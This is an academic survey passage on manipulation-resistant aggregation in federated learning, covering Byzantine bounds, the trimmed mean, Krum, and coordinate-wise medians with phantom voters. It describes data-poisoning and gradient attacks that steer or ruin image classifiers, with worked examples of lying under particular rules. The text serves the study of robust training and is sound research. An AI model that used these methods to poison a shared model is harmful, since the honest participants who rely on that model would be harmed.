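In 2022, Farhadkhani and colleagues tested the counter-gradient attack on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Ten honest users each had 6,000 images. The strategic user's target was a model that labels each digit as the next one, and 9 as 0, so its accuracy on the true labels is zero. Local models took only one gradient step per round, although the convergence proof assumes that honest users refit them fully.

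The attack reduced the distance between the global model and the target to zero under the squared penalty, but it failed under the unsquared penalty. Farhadkhani and colleagues tried only this attack and note that it is not the best possible one against the unsquared penalty, so the test doesn't show that the unsquared penalty is strategyproof. The attack also worked on the last layer of a deep network that sorted photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes.

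They also converted the MNIST attack into a data attack by crafting images that were especially informative about the false model. With 2,000 of these against 60,000 honest images, the global model adopted the shifted labels. The attack is less practical than this result suggests, because a simple check could have caught the crafted images, whose pixel values were outside the normal range, and a version with valid pixel values needed far more examples. Training also converged slowly, so the researchers started it near the expected result. The experiment therefore shows that training settles at the poisoned model, but not how quickly an ordinary run would reach it.

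Later experiments tested whether data attacks can do as much damage in deep networks when training updates every layer. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) tried to ruin a CIFAR-10 classifier instead of steering it to a chosen model. Under plain averaging, an attacker controlling only 1% of the contributions could use gradient attacks to reduce its accuracy to about 10%, no better than guessing. Poisoned images at the same 1% level made training diverge in three of four runs.

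The data attack was less reliable, however, and never ruined the model when the server used Adam, a common update method that rescales each step. With a fifth of the contributions poisoned, the best accuracy fell from about 67% to between 61% and 63%. The attacker could also see the current model and craft new images in every round, whereas the 2022 theorem concerns a dataset that stays fixed. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025) found in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* that an attacker limited to changing some labels can still seriously reduce accuracy under averaging.

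### Limits that apply to every algorithm

A better aggregation rule can prevent one user from controlling the outcome, but no algorithm can fully protect the honest average. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove two limits, adapting earlier results on Byzantine users. Suppose f of n users are Byzantine, meaning they may submit any data, while the honest users supply as much data as the algorithm needs. The algorithm should guarantee, with high probability and up to an arbitrarily small error, that the distance from the global model to the average of the honest users' preferred models is at most C times the largest distance between any two of those preferred models.

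No algorithm can give this guarantee for any C if f is at least n/2. Suppose that half the users prefer −1, the other half prefer 1, and all of them answer accordingly. Either half could be the honest one. The members of each half agree perfectly, so the guarantee requires an outcome of almost exactly −1 if the first half is honest and almost exactly 1 if the second half is. The data are identical in both cases, so no algorithm can satisfy both requirements.

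Second, no algorithm can achieve a C below f/(n − f). Suppose that n − f users submit data for 0 and f users submit data for 1. If the users at 1 are Byzantine, the honest users agree on 0, so the outcome must be 0. But the data would be the same if f of the users at 0 were Byzantine instead. The honest average would then be f/(n − f) and the largest honest disagreement would be 1, so an outcome of 0 would miss the average by f/(n − f) times that disagreement.

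With five users, this makes C at least 1/4 if one is Byzantine and 2/3 if two are. The same example gives the lower bound of f/(n − 2f) on the robustness coefficient.

In both proofs, the Byzantine users submit what an honest person with a different opinion would submit, so nobody can identify them by inspecting the data. The unavoidable error also grows as the honest users' preferred values move further apart. If one of five users is Byzantine, the unavoidable error is 0.025 when the honest values span 0.1, and 1 when they span 4.

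A related limit holds for training over many rounds. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) proves that if f of the n users have poisoned data, they can cause an unavoidable error proportional to f/n times the variance of the honest users' gradients. For a broad class of losses, a robust training method keeps the error to the same order even if those f users send arbitrary gradients instead of gradients computed from poisoned data.

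Gradient attacks and data attacks can still differ in their effect on new data. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, point out that the 2022 equivalence covers only plain averaging. For a robust rule that averages the n − f gradients whose directions agree best, they compared how each attack affects the gap between the honest users' training loss and their expected loss on new examples. When at least a third of the users are Byzantine, a gradient attack can make this gap larger than any data attack can, by a factor of order (n − f)/√(f(n − 2f)). That expression is 2 when f is n/3 and grows as f approaches n/2.

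The difference arises because a gradient attacker can watch the training and react to a change in a single honest example, while a data attacker must choose a dataset before training starts. In simulations with 15 users, Boudou and colleagues found a larger gap under gradient attacks for every number of attackers from one to seven. When fewer than a third of the users are attackers, they could not prove that the difference is more than a constant factor.

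Averaging can also be the better choice when attackers are limited in what they can do. In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) consider users who may change the labels in their data but must otherwise follow the rules, such as hackers who mark spam as legitimate email. False labels can distort a gradient only by a limited amount, so the lie of 25 is impossible. If honest users' data differ enough, averaging has a smaller worst-case error than the robust rules they analysed, and their experiments support this result.

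Suppose users report a single parameter that must lie between 0 and 10. Six users report honestly, three of them 0 and three 10, and a seventh falsely reports 10. The average of the honest reports is 5. With all seven reports, the average is 5.71 and the median is 10, so the average is closer to the honest average than the median is. Averaging is still not strategyproof, because the seventh user gains by lying if they prefer a high value.

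## Trimmed mean and Krum

The trimmed mean and Krum are common replacements for averaging that discard some reports. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter, and Krum keeps only the report closest to its neighbours. Both limit the damage that a few Byzantine users can do, but calculations with the five users who prefer 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7 show that a user can still gain by lying under either rule.

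### Dropping the extremes

The server first sets f, the number of Byzantine users to tolerate, which must be less than half of n. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) defines the trimmed mean as follows.

1. For each parameter, sort the n reported values.
2. Drop the f lowest and the f highest.
3. Average the n − 2f values that remain.

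With f = 1 and honest reports, the server drops 1 and 7 and averages 2, 3 and 4 to get 3. If the user who prefers 4 reports 7 instead, the reports become 1, 2, 3, 7 and 7. The server then drops the 1 and one 7, and the average of 2, 3 and 7 is 4. The lie reduces the distance between the result and the user's preferred value from 1 to 0, so the strategic gain is infinite.

The lie works because the reports that survive the trimming still enter an ordinary average. Let a₁ ≤ … ≤ aₙ₋₁ be the other users' values. If the strategic user reports s, the outcome is

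(s′ + a_{f+1} + … + a_{n−f−1}) / (n − 2f),

where s′ is the value closest to s between a_f and a_{n−f}. Inside that range, raising the report by 1 raises the outcome by 1/(n − 2f), which is a third here. Outside it, further exaggeration changes nothing. For the user who prefers 4, the others report 1, 2, 3 and 7, so the achievable set runs from 2 to 4.

The user who prefers 2 can also gain, because reporting 1 lowers the outcome from 3 to 2.67. The users who prefer 1 and 7 cannot, since the server already drops their reports and a more moderate report could only move the outcome away from them. So in this example, only the moderate users have an incentive to exaggerate.

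With f = 0, the trimmed mean is the average. If n is odd and f = (n − 1)/2, only the middle value remains, so the rule is the median, which is strategyproof for one parameter. For f between these extremes, one user can move the outcome by at most (a_{n−f} − a_f)/(n − 2f). With 1,000 users and f = 100, that is 1/800 of the distance between the two cut-off values. A user whose preferred value lies in this small interval can still make the outcome match it exactly, but gains very little.

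Under the trimmed mean, unlike under averaging, users also reach a point where exaggerating further doesn't help them. If the users who prefer 1, 2 and 3 all report 1 and the other two report 7, the trimmed mean is (1 + 1 + 7)/3 = 3, and no user can do better by changing their report alone. The outcome is the same as if everyone had reported honestly, but the server would see two opposed camps instead of five different opinions.

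### Choosing the report with the closest neighbours

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proposed Krum, which works on whole vectors instead of separate parameters.

1. For each report, find the n − f − 2 nearest other reports.
2. Add up the squared distances to them. The total is the report's score.
3. Output the report with the lowest score.

This number of neighbours follows *ByzSecAgg* (2023), which requires n > 2f + 2, so five users are just enough to tolerate one Byzantine user. Each report's score then depends on its two nearest neighbours. The table shows the scores when everyone is honest and when the user who prefers 7 reports 4.

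| Preferred value | Honest report | Score | Report with one lie | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | **2** | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | **2** | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | **1** |
| 7 | 7 | 25 | 4 | **1** |

Honest reports produce a tie between 2 and 3. After the lie, Krum selects 4. The fifth user is now 3 away from the outcome instead of 4 or 5, a strategic gain of 1.33 or 1.67 depending on how the server breaks the tie.

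Here the user gains by moderating their report. An honest 7 has no close neighbours, so Krum does not select it, while a false 4 matches the real 4 and lowers the scores of both. The fifth user can make Krum select any value from 1 to 4, the full range of the other reports, by reporting that value. Under the trimmed mean, the same user can only reach values from 2 to 3.

With so few users, small details of the rule matter. Bareilles and colleagues count one more neighbour, for a total of three. After the lie, the report of 3 then has a score of 3 and the two reports of 4 each have a score of 5, so Krum selects 3. Under this version, the lie helps only if the server would have broken the original tie in favour of 2.

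Many practitioners prefer MultiKrum, which averages the m reports with the lowest scores. With m = 4 and honest reports, it discards the 7 and outputs 2.5. If the fifth user reports 4.9 instead of 7, the report of 1 has the highest score, whether the server counts two neighbours or three, so MultiKrum discards it and outputs (2 + 3 + 4 + 4.9)/4 = 3.475. The user has lowered their report just enough to keep it in the average, which moves the output closer to 7.

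### The robustness guarantee

Current work usually measures robustness with a definition from *Fixing by Mixing*. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any reports x₁, …, xₙ and every set S of n − f users,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − f)) Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²,

where S stands for the honest users, x̄ is the average of their reports and the sum runs over S. The smallest such κ is the rule's robustness coefficient.

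The guarantee carries over to training. Suppose the variance of the honest users' gradients never exceeds G², and their average loss is smooth with constant L. After T rounds of gradient descent with step size 1/L, *Fixing by Mixing* proves that the training finds a model at which the squared length of the honest users' average gradient is at most

4κG² + 4L(initial loss − lowest possible loss)/T.

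The second term vanishes with more rounds, but the first remains however long training continues.

None of this removes the incentive to lie. If the user who falsely reports 7 in the trimmed-mean example counts as the one Byzantine user, the other reports are 1, 2, 3 and 7, with an average of 3.25 and a variance of 5.19. Even the lowest possible κ for five users and f = 1, which is 1/3, allows any outcome between about 1.93 and 4.57, including both the honest outcome of 3 and the manipulated outcome of 4.

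*Fixing by Mixing* gives the following values of κ, leaving out constant factors and writing r for f/(n − 2f).

| Rule | κ, up to a constant factor | When the Byzantine share is very small |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | r(1 + r) | close to zero |
| Krum | 1 + r | a constant |
| Geometric median | (1 + r)² | a constant |
| Coordinate-wise median | (1 + r)² | a constant |
| Lower limit for any rule | r | close to zero |

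The trimmed mean does best because it still averages most of the reports. Krum outputs a single report, which may be far from the average even if nobody attacks. If just under half the reports are 1 and the rest are 0, Krum outputs 0 although the average is close to 1/2. Bareilles and colleagues use this example to bound Krum's coefficient from below. With 100 users, 10 of them Byzantine, they show it is between 1.20 and 6.56. For MultiKrum with m = 90, the bounds are 0.5 and 2.62. These ranges overlap, so they do not prove that MultiKrum is more robust, although experiments suggest it is. The paper leaves open the problem of finding tight coefficients for the trimmed mean and both medians.

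*Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L0, L1)-Smoothness* (Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) uses plain distances instead of squared ones. Its κ for the geometric median is 2(1 + r), so with one Byzantine user among five, the outcome is at most 2.67 times as far from the honest average as honest reports are on average. Its bound for the coordinate-wise median is larger by a factor of √d, where d is the number of parameters, so it is 1,000 times weaker for a model with a million parameters. The factor comes from adding plain distances parameter by parameter. Squared distances add up exactly across parameters, so the bound in *Fixing by Mixing* does not depend on d.

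That paper also offers nearest neighbour mixing as a way to improve the weaker rules. Before aggregating, the server replaces each report with the average of the n − f reports nearest to it, including the report itself. This reduces κ for Krum and both medians to the order of f/n, which is the best possible. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui, 2025) shows why this can matter when users train without a server and instead exchange models with a few random peers. Its convergence proof requires κ + 1/h < 1/6, where h is the smallest number of honest models in any user's sample. Without mixing, Krum cannot meet this condition because its κ is too large even with one Byzantine user.

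Although mixing improves the robustness bound, it can make a strategyproof rule manipulable. In the five-user example, the ordinary median is 3 and nobody gains by misreporting. After mixing with f = 1, the users who report 1, 2 and 3 all have an average of 2.5, so the median becomes 2.5. If the user who prefers 7 reports 4.9 instead, three of the five averages become 3.475, and the median rises to 3.475.

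### Where the outcome can lie

Robustness can also mean that the outcome stays inside a region set by the honest reports, whatever the Byzantine users send. Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues (2026) compare several such requirements, called validity conditions, in *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*.

The strictest of these, convex validity, requires the outcome to lie in the convex hull of the honest reports, the smallest convex region that contains them all. This is generally possible only if n > (d + 1)f, so a model with a million parameters would need more than a million users to tolerate one attacker.

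Box validity only requires each parameter of the outcome to lie between the lowest and highest honest values for that parameter. The trimmed mean satisfies it because the server drops the f highest and f lowest values, and at most f values can lie on each side of the honest range. But a corner of the box can be far from every honest report. If the smallest ball enclosing the honest reports has radius r, an outcome in the box can be up to √d · r from the ball's centre.

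Cambus and colleagues propose using the ball itself, enlarged by a factor c. An ideal rule can keep c below √2 whenever honest users are a majority. For the geometric median, they prove that c = 2(n − f)/(n − 2f) is enough, which is 2.67 with one Byzantine user among five. They also prove that c = 1.08 is not always enough for this rule. For the medoid, which is the report with the smallest total distance to the others, their bound is (3n − 2f)/(n − 2f), or 4.33 in the same case.

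A bound on κ gives a similar guarantee for Krum. The variance of the honest reports is at most the squared radius of their enclosing ball, so the outcome is within √κ radii of the honest average. With 10 Byzantine users among 100, κ is at most 6.56, which limits the distance to about 2.6 radii.

For a single parameter, the convex hull, the box and the ball are all the same interval, from the lowest honest report to the highest. In the five-user example, the outcome stays inside this interval after either lie. The trimmed mean moves from 3 to 4 while the other users' reports span 1 to 7, and Krum moves to 4 while they span 1 to 4. A user can therefore gain by lying even when the outcome satisfies all these conditions.

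How well a rule performs can depend on the benchmark. In *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning*, Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025) measure how close a rule comes to the geometric median of the honest reports, relative to the uncertainty about which reports are honest. They prove that Krum offers no bounded approximation by this measure. This is compatible with Krum's finite κ because κ allows an error in proportion to the honest users' spread, which can be much larger than the uncertainty about their geometric median.

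### Replacing one user's report

Xiang and colleagues study how far the outcome can move when one honest user's update changes and all the others stay the same. They need this figure for privacy, because the server hides each user's contribution by adding random noise in proportion to it, but it also limits what a lie can achieve. Suppose n ≥ (2 + ν)f for some positive ν. If one user's value for a parameter changes from h to h′, the trimmed mean changes by at most

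(|h − h′|/n) · √(1 + 4(2 + ν)²f/(ν²n)).

When the user who prefers 4 reports 7, this bound is 1.08 and the actual change is 1. The paper's experiments had 1,000 users, 250 of them Byzantine, which makes the square root about 2.24, so changing one value by 1 could move the outcome by at most 0.0022. With privacy noise added, the trimmed mean was consistently more accurate than the other robust methods on two image datasets. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to its low sensitivity, which lets the server add less noise.

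Neither median's worst-case sensitivity shrinks in this way as the number of users grows. Suppose 500 users report 0, another 500 report 1, and one more user prefers 0.6. That user can set the median anywhere from 0 to 1 but gains nothing by lying, because an honest report already gives 0.6. Under the trimmed mean with f = 100, the same user has almost no influence but does gain by lying, because reporting 1 instead of 0.6 raises the outcome from 0.5001 to 0.5006.

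## The median taken coordinate by coordinate

One user can sometimes move the median a long way, but never closer to their preferred value than an honest report would. The proof for one parameter takes a few lines, and it extends to models with many parameters if the server takes the median of each parameter separately and users judge outcomes by Euclidean distance.

### One parameter

Suppose the number of users is odd, and let b₁ ≤ … ≤ b₂ₘ be the reports of everyone except the strategic user, who reports s. The median is then

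- bₘ if s is below bₘ,
- s if s lies between bₘ and bₘ₊₁,
- bₘ₊₁ if s is above bₘ₊₁.

The achievable set is therefore the interval from bₘ to bₘ₊₁, and the median is the point in that interval nearest to s. A user who honestly reports t gets the point nearest to t. Lying can only produce another point in the same interval, and none is closer to t.

The table applies this to the five users who prefer 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7.

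| Preferred value | Other reports | Achievable set | Outcome if honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4, 7 | 3 to 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 4, 7 | 3 to 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4, 7 | 2 to 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 7 | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 to 3 | 3 |

The lies that worked under other rules do not change the median. It stays at 3 if the fifth user reports 25, as they did to control the average, or 4, as they did to manipulate Krum. It also stays at 3 if the user who prefers 4 reports 7, which helped them under the trimmed mean.

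The median is also group strategyproof. A group can raise it above 3 only if at least one member who prefers 3 or less reports a higher value, and the higher median is worse for that member.

Border and Jordan (1981), in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*, call such rules uncompromising. If a user's preferred value lies above the outcome, reporting any other value above the outcome doesn't change the outcome, and the same holds below. They prove that every uncompromising rule is strategyproof. They also prove that the converse holds if users judge outcomes by distance from their preferred value and the rule respects unanimity, meaning that it outputs a value whenever all users report that value.

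The condition matters, as shown by a rule that outputs −1 if no report is above 0 and +1 otherwise. This rule is strategyproof for users who judge by distance, but if everyone reports 0, any one of them can change the outcome from −1 to +1 by reporting a positive number. Border and Jordan also show that a differentiable uncompromising rule must either be constant or follow one fixed user. The sharp corners in the median's response to a report are therefore unavoidable, which is inconvenient in machine learning, where optimisation usually relies on smooth functions.

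### Phantom voters

With an even number of users, the server can keep the median strategyproof by adding one fixed report. A fixed report of −∞ selects the lower of the two middle reports. With this report, if users report 1, 2, 2.5 and 4, the outcome is 2, and the user who prefers 2.5 can't raise it by exaggerating. A fixed report of 3 would instead make the outcome 2.5.

Fixed reports of this kind are now called phantom voters. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied rules that use only each user's preferred value and treat users alike (anonymity), where users may have any single-peaked preferences. He showed that such a rule is strategyproof and efficient exactly when it is the median of the n real reports and n − 1 phantoms. Efficient, or Pareto optimal, means that no other outcome would be better for some user and worse for none.

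Phantoms do not affect the proof of strategyproofness, because a strategic user can treat them as other people's reports. With n − 1 phantoms, the n real users are always a majority, so if they all report the same value, the rule outputs it. *Approximately Strategy-proof Mechanisms for (Constrained) Facility Location* (Sui and Boutilier, 2015) states the theorem without the efficiency requirement, which allows n + 1 phantoms. If all n + 1 are at the same value, the rule outputs that value whatever the users report.

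By placing the phantoms, the server can choose among very different rules. The table shows some choices for the five users.

| Four phantoms | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| −∞, −∞, +∞, +∞ | 3 | Ordinary median |
| −∞, −∞, −∞, −∞ | 1 | Lowest report |
| −∞, 3.5, 3.5, +∞ | 3.5 | Keeps 3.5 unless at least four users want to move it the same way |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 4 | Responds to the sizes of opposing camps |

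The third rule would suit a network that requires broad agreement before changing an existing threshold of 3.5. The fourth suits reports between 0 and 10. If two users report 10 and three report 0, it outputs 4, which is the average, whereas the ordinary median outputs 0. It matches the average whenever every user reports either 0 or 10, but users still can't gain by lying. The server must fix the phantoms before it receives the reports, since otherwise users could influence them.

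A server can give users different weights, for example by counting a hospital's report three times if it has three times as much data. The achievable set is still an interval, and an honest report still gives the point in it nearest the user's true value, although the proof assumes that users can't falsify their weights. Rules that treat users differently can have many more phantoms, up to 2ⁿ by Border and Jordan's count. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) connects the phantom description to one that lists, for each value, the coalitions that can push the outcome at least that far.

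### Many parameters

The coordinate-wise median applies the one-parameter rule to each parameter separately. Let z be the outcome and t a user's preferred model. The squared Euclidean distance between them is

‖z − t‖² = (z₁ − t₁)² + … + (z_d − t_d)².

The i-th entry of the user's report affects only zᵢ, which can take any value in an interval determined by the other reports. The achievable set is therefore a box, with one interval for each parameter. An honest report makes each term as small as its interval allows. Because the user can choose the entries independently, an honest report also minimises the sum.

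For example, suppose the other two users report (0, 0) and (0, 6), and the third prefers (6, 0). The median's first parameter is 0 whatever the third user reports, but their report can set the second anywhere from 0 to 6. An honest report gives (0, 0), the closest of these points to (6, 0).

The proof still works if users give the parameters different weights, as long as each term involves only one parameter. In their learning system Licchavi, Farhadkhani and colleagues penalise disagreement on each parameter separately. They extend their results to every distance that does not depend on the signs of the coordinates.

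The outcome depends on the choice of axes. For users at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 6), the rule gives (0, 0). If the server rotates the axes by 45 degrees, takes the medians and rotates back, it gets (3, 3). Both versions are strategyproof for Euclidean distance, but the first gives one user exactly what they want, while the second leaves every user 4.24 from their preferred point. In a machine-learning model, the axes depend on how its designers happened to parameterise it.

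### Which other rules are strategyproof

Mathematicians have completely described the alternatives for two parameters and Euclidean distance. *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (Goel and Hann-Caruthers, 2020) collects three theorems for an odd number of users. All three concern anonymous rules and allow any pair of perpendicular axes.

- Kim and Roush (1984) proved that a continuous anonymous rule is strategyproof exactly when it is a coordinate-wise median with n + 1 phantoms.
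- Peters, van der Stel and Storcken (1993) replaced continuity with unanimity, which reduces the number of phantoms to n − 1.
- The same three authors had shown in 1992 that a Pareto optimal rule needs no phantoms at all.

The last theorem implies that the geometric median is not strategyproof, because it is anonymous and Pareto optimal but is not a coordinate-wise median.

Border and Jordan's 1983 theorem covers any number of parameters but places stricter conditions on the rule. Users may have any separable preferences, meaning that their ranking of values for one parameter doesn't depend on the others, and that outcomes get worse along any straight line away from their preferred model. Two users with the same preferred model may care mostly about different parameters. If a rule respects unanimity and is strategyproof for all such users, it depends only on their preferred models and splits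 into separate one-parameter rules, each a median with phantoms or its weighted equivalent.

Barberà, Massó and Serizawa (1998), in *Strategy-Proof voting on Compact Ranges*, consider restrictions on which outcomes are possible. Their theorem has four conditions.

1. The set of possible outcomes is closed and bounded, and is not flat anywhere. For two parameters, it could be a disc or a triangle but not a line.
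2. Each user's preferred model belongs to this set.
3. Users prefer a point z′ to a different point z whenever z′ lies in the smallest box containing z and their preferred model.
4. The rule respects unanimity and can produce every outcome in the set.

Any strategyproof rule must then again choose each parameter by some variant of the median. If the set is a box, any combination of these variants works. Otherwise, separately chosen values may combine into a point outside the set, so the rules for different parameters must also satisfy a joint condition called the intersection property. For some shapes, this condition gives a few users a great deal of power, although non-dictatorial rules exist for essentially every shape the theorem covers.

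Neither theorem settles what happens with more than two parameters if everyone uses plain Euclidean distance. A rule then has to deter fewer kinds of user, so in principle more rules could be strategyproof. Euclidean distance also singles out no axes, so nothing in the users' preferences forces a rule to treat parameters separately. Jia (2026), in *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces*, proves that it must do so anyway if it meets four conditions:

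- It is anonymous.
- It respects unanimity.
- If all reports shift by the same vector, the outcome shifts by that vector too.
- One user cannot move the outcome arbitrarily far while the other reports stay fixed.

The rule then has a single set of perpendicular axes along which it always picks the same rank, such as the median or the second-lowest report. The proof starts from the fact that an honest report must produce the nearest point in the user's achievable set. Unanimity and strategyproofness make the rule continuous, which forces that set to be convex. Most of the paper then shows that these sets are boxes with common axes.

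### When parameters interact

The proof fails if a user's best value for one parameter depends on another. Suppose the other two users report (0, 0) and (1, 1), and a third user prefers (2, 0). Let dx and dy be the outcome's gaps from this target, and suppose the third user's cost is

(dx + dy)² + 0.1(dx − dy)².

An honest report gives the outcome (1, 0), with dx = −1, dy = 0 and a cost of 1.1. If the user reports (2, 1) instead, the outcome is (1, 1), with dx = −1 and dy = 1. The first term of the cost is then zero, and the cost falls to 0.4. The best lie, about (2, 0.82), reduces it to 0.36. Reporting (2, 1) increases the Euclidean distance from 1 to 1.41, so a user who judged by distance would not do it.

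This kind of cost arises naturally in linear regression. The formula expands to 1.1dx² + 1.8dx·dy + 1.1dy². This is the mean squared difference between the outcome model's predictions and the preferred model's predictions when two input features each have a mean square of 1.1 and their product averages 0.9. The features largely measure the same thing, so an excess in one parameter can offset a shortfall in the other. Users who care about predictions will often have costs like this, because real features are often correlated.

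If all users have the same cost formula, the server can fix the problem by changing the axes. Here it takes the medians of the sums x + y, which are 0, 2 and 2, and of the differences x − y, which are 0, 0 and 2. The medians are 2 and 0, which correspond to the model (1, 1), so the third user's cost is 0.4 when they report honestly. The cost splits into one term for the sum and one for the difference, so the coordinate-wise proof applies again.

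This remedy fails when users' data have different correlations, because no single set of axes suits everyone. Border and Jordan prove that if users' quadratic losses may include even small interaction terms, any strategyproof rule that respects unanimity is a dictatorship. The theorem covers worst cases and does not show that users gain much by misreporting when interactions are weak. *Maximal Domains of Preferences Preserving Strategy-Proofness for Generalized Median Voter Schemes* (Barberà, Massó and Neme, 1999) describes the largest set of preferences for which a given generalized median rule stays strategyproof. This set depends on how the rule divides power among users.

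### When everyone gains by lying

With three or more parameters, the coordinate-wise median can produce an outcome that every user would agree to change. Suppose three users prefer (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If they report truthfully, each parameter has two reports of 0 and one of 1, so the outcome is (0, 0, 0), at distance 1 from each user's preference. If all three report (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), that becomes the outcome and each distance falls to 0.816. No user can get closer by misreporting alone, so the example is consistent with individual strategyproofness.

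The honest outcome also lies outside the convex hull of the reports. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give an example in which each number is the share of a budget that goes to one project. All three users want to spend the whole budget, but the rule spends none of it. The researchers also warn against using the rule on covariance matrices, because the separately chosen entries may not form a valid covariance matrix.

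With two parameters and an odd number of users, the outcome is Pareto optimal, so the whole group can't gain by lying together. A smaller coalition can still gain by lying, leaving others worse off.

Correcting the outcome afterwards can make the rule manipulable. Suppose the server divides any unspent budget equally among the three projects. Two users report (0, 0.2, 0.8) and (0, 0.6, 0.4), and the third prefers (0.6, 0.4, 0). If the third user reports honestly, the medians are (0, 0.4, 0.4), which the correction changes to about (0.07, 0.47, 0.47), at distance 0.712 from that user's preference. If the user instead reports (0.7, 0.3, 0), the corrected outcome is (0.1, 0.4, 0.5), at distance 0.707. The gain is small, but the rule is no longer strategyproof. Sui and Boutilier find the same problem when a server moves the outcome to the nearest option on a fixed list, although with only one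 parameter this rule remains strategyproof, even against groups.

The server can avoid the unspent budget by taking medians for only the first two shares and giving the third project the remainder, but the choice of which share to leave out can then determine which user wins. In the first example, the medians of the first two shares are both 0, so the third project receives everything.

Sui and Boutilier also studied how much groups can gain. Suppose half the users prefer (a, 0), the other half prefer (0, a), and the server takes the lower of the two middle values. The outcome is (0, 0), at distance a from everyone, but if all users report (a/2, a/2), the distance falls to 0.707a. Each user's absolute gain is therefore 0.293a, which grows without limit as a increases. The strategic gain in this example is 1.41 for every a.

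They give a bound that can be much tighter when the set of preferred models is known. A coalition will accept a new outcome only if it is no further from any member's preferred model than the honest outcome is. The outcomes each member would accept therefore form a ball around their preferred model, with the honest outcome on its surface, and the new outcome must lie where all the balls overlap. The members also have no reason to change a parameter whose honest value is outside the range of their preferences. The bound is the largest gain available among the outcomes that meet both conditions.

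They then estimated gains from 3,800 complete ballots in the 2002 Irish general election, after fitting voters to positions in two dimensions. As they added honest voters, up to 100, the chance that some pair could gain by lying rose from 9.7% to 100%, but the average gain for the most successful pair fell from 6.2% of their original distance to 0.33%. The small gain is reassuring for small coalitions, especially as the simulated pairs could see everyone else's vote. It is weak evidence about someone who controls many accounts, or about models with far more than two parameters.

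### The cost in total distance

The coordinate-wise median does not generally minimise users' total Euclidean distance from the outcome. Its approximation ratio is the largest possible value of its total distance divided by the smallest achievable total. For two parameters and an odd number n of users, Goel and Hann-Caruthers proved that this ratio is exactly

√2 · √(n² + 1)/(n + 1).

The worst-case ratio is 1.118 for three users and 1.202 for five, and it approaches 1.414 as n grows. With three users, the worst case has reports at (−2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1). The rule outputs (0, 0), for a total distance of 5, while (0, 1) gives 4.47. Goel and Hann-Caruthers find such cases by moving reports towards the best outcome until any further movement would change the coordinate-wise median. This never lowers the ratio and leaves a much simpler arrangement to analyse.

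Gravin and Jia (2025), in *Approximation guarantees of Median Mechanism in ℝᵈ*, proved that the ratio never exceeds √(6√3 − 8), about 1.547, in any dimension. They also constructed examples whose ratios approach this value as the number of parameters d grows, so no smaller bound holds in every dimension. A shorter argument gives a bound of only √d, which is 1,000 for a million parameters. This argument works because the coordinate-wise median minimises the sum of coordinate gaps, and for any two points this sum is between their Euclidean distance and √d times that distance.

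No deterministic, anonymous, strategyproof rule has a smaller worst-case ratio than the coordinate-wise median. Goel and Hann-Caruthers proved this for two parameters and an odd number of users, and Jia extended it to any number of parameters and at least three users. Jia first shows that any better rule could be turned into one that picks a fixed rank along each axis. Reversing an axis changes the k-th lowest report into the k-th highest. The outcomes under all combinations of reversals form the corners of a box that contains the coordinate-wise median. Total distance is convex, so it is no larger at the median than at the worst corner. The competing rule's worst-case ratio is therefore at least as large as the median's.

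Treating users differently can help in a small federation. With four users and at least three parameters, the coordinate-wise median's ratio is at least 1.488. Jia shows that counting one chosen user's report twice reduces it to 1.414 and keeps the rule strategyproof. The other three users may not accept this arrangement, and any advantage from treating users differently disappears as the number of users grows.

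*Strategyproof Mechanisms for Euclidean Facility Location Problems under Lₚ-norm Social Cost* (Chan, Lin and Wang, 2026) shows that, for two parameters, rotating the axes by a random angle before taking the medians lowers the ratio for expected total distance from 1.414 to 4/π, about 1.273. Users still can't gain by lying, because the rule is strategyproof for every angle. The known benefit is smaller in high dimensions, where the paper reports a result by Barak that places the ratio between roughly 1.41 and 1.547.

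The choice of rule also depends on which measure of distance the server wants to minimize. For two parameters, Chan and colleagues prove that the coordinate-wise median's sum of squared distances to the users is at most twice that of the average, which minimizes this sum. The median's largest distance to any user is also at most twice the minimum. Again, no anonymous strategyproof rule without randomness has better worst-case guarantees.

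They also analyse a random rule that outputs the average half the time and a randomly chosen user's report otherwise. This rule is strategyproof for users who want to minimise their expected distance. If a user's report is δ away from their preferred model, the average moves by δ/n, which reduces their expected distance by at most δ/(2n). But the server outputs that user's report with probability 1/(2n), and the lie then increases their distance by δ, so the expected increase is at least as large as the reduction. For the square root of the sum of squared distances, the rule's ratio is at most 1.21 in any dimension, compared with 1.41 for the coordinate-wise median in the plane. However, a Byzantine user who doesn't care about their own distance can still ruin the average, which the server uses half the time.

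## The geometric median

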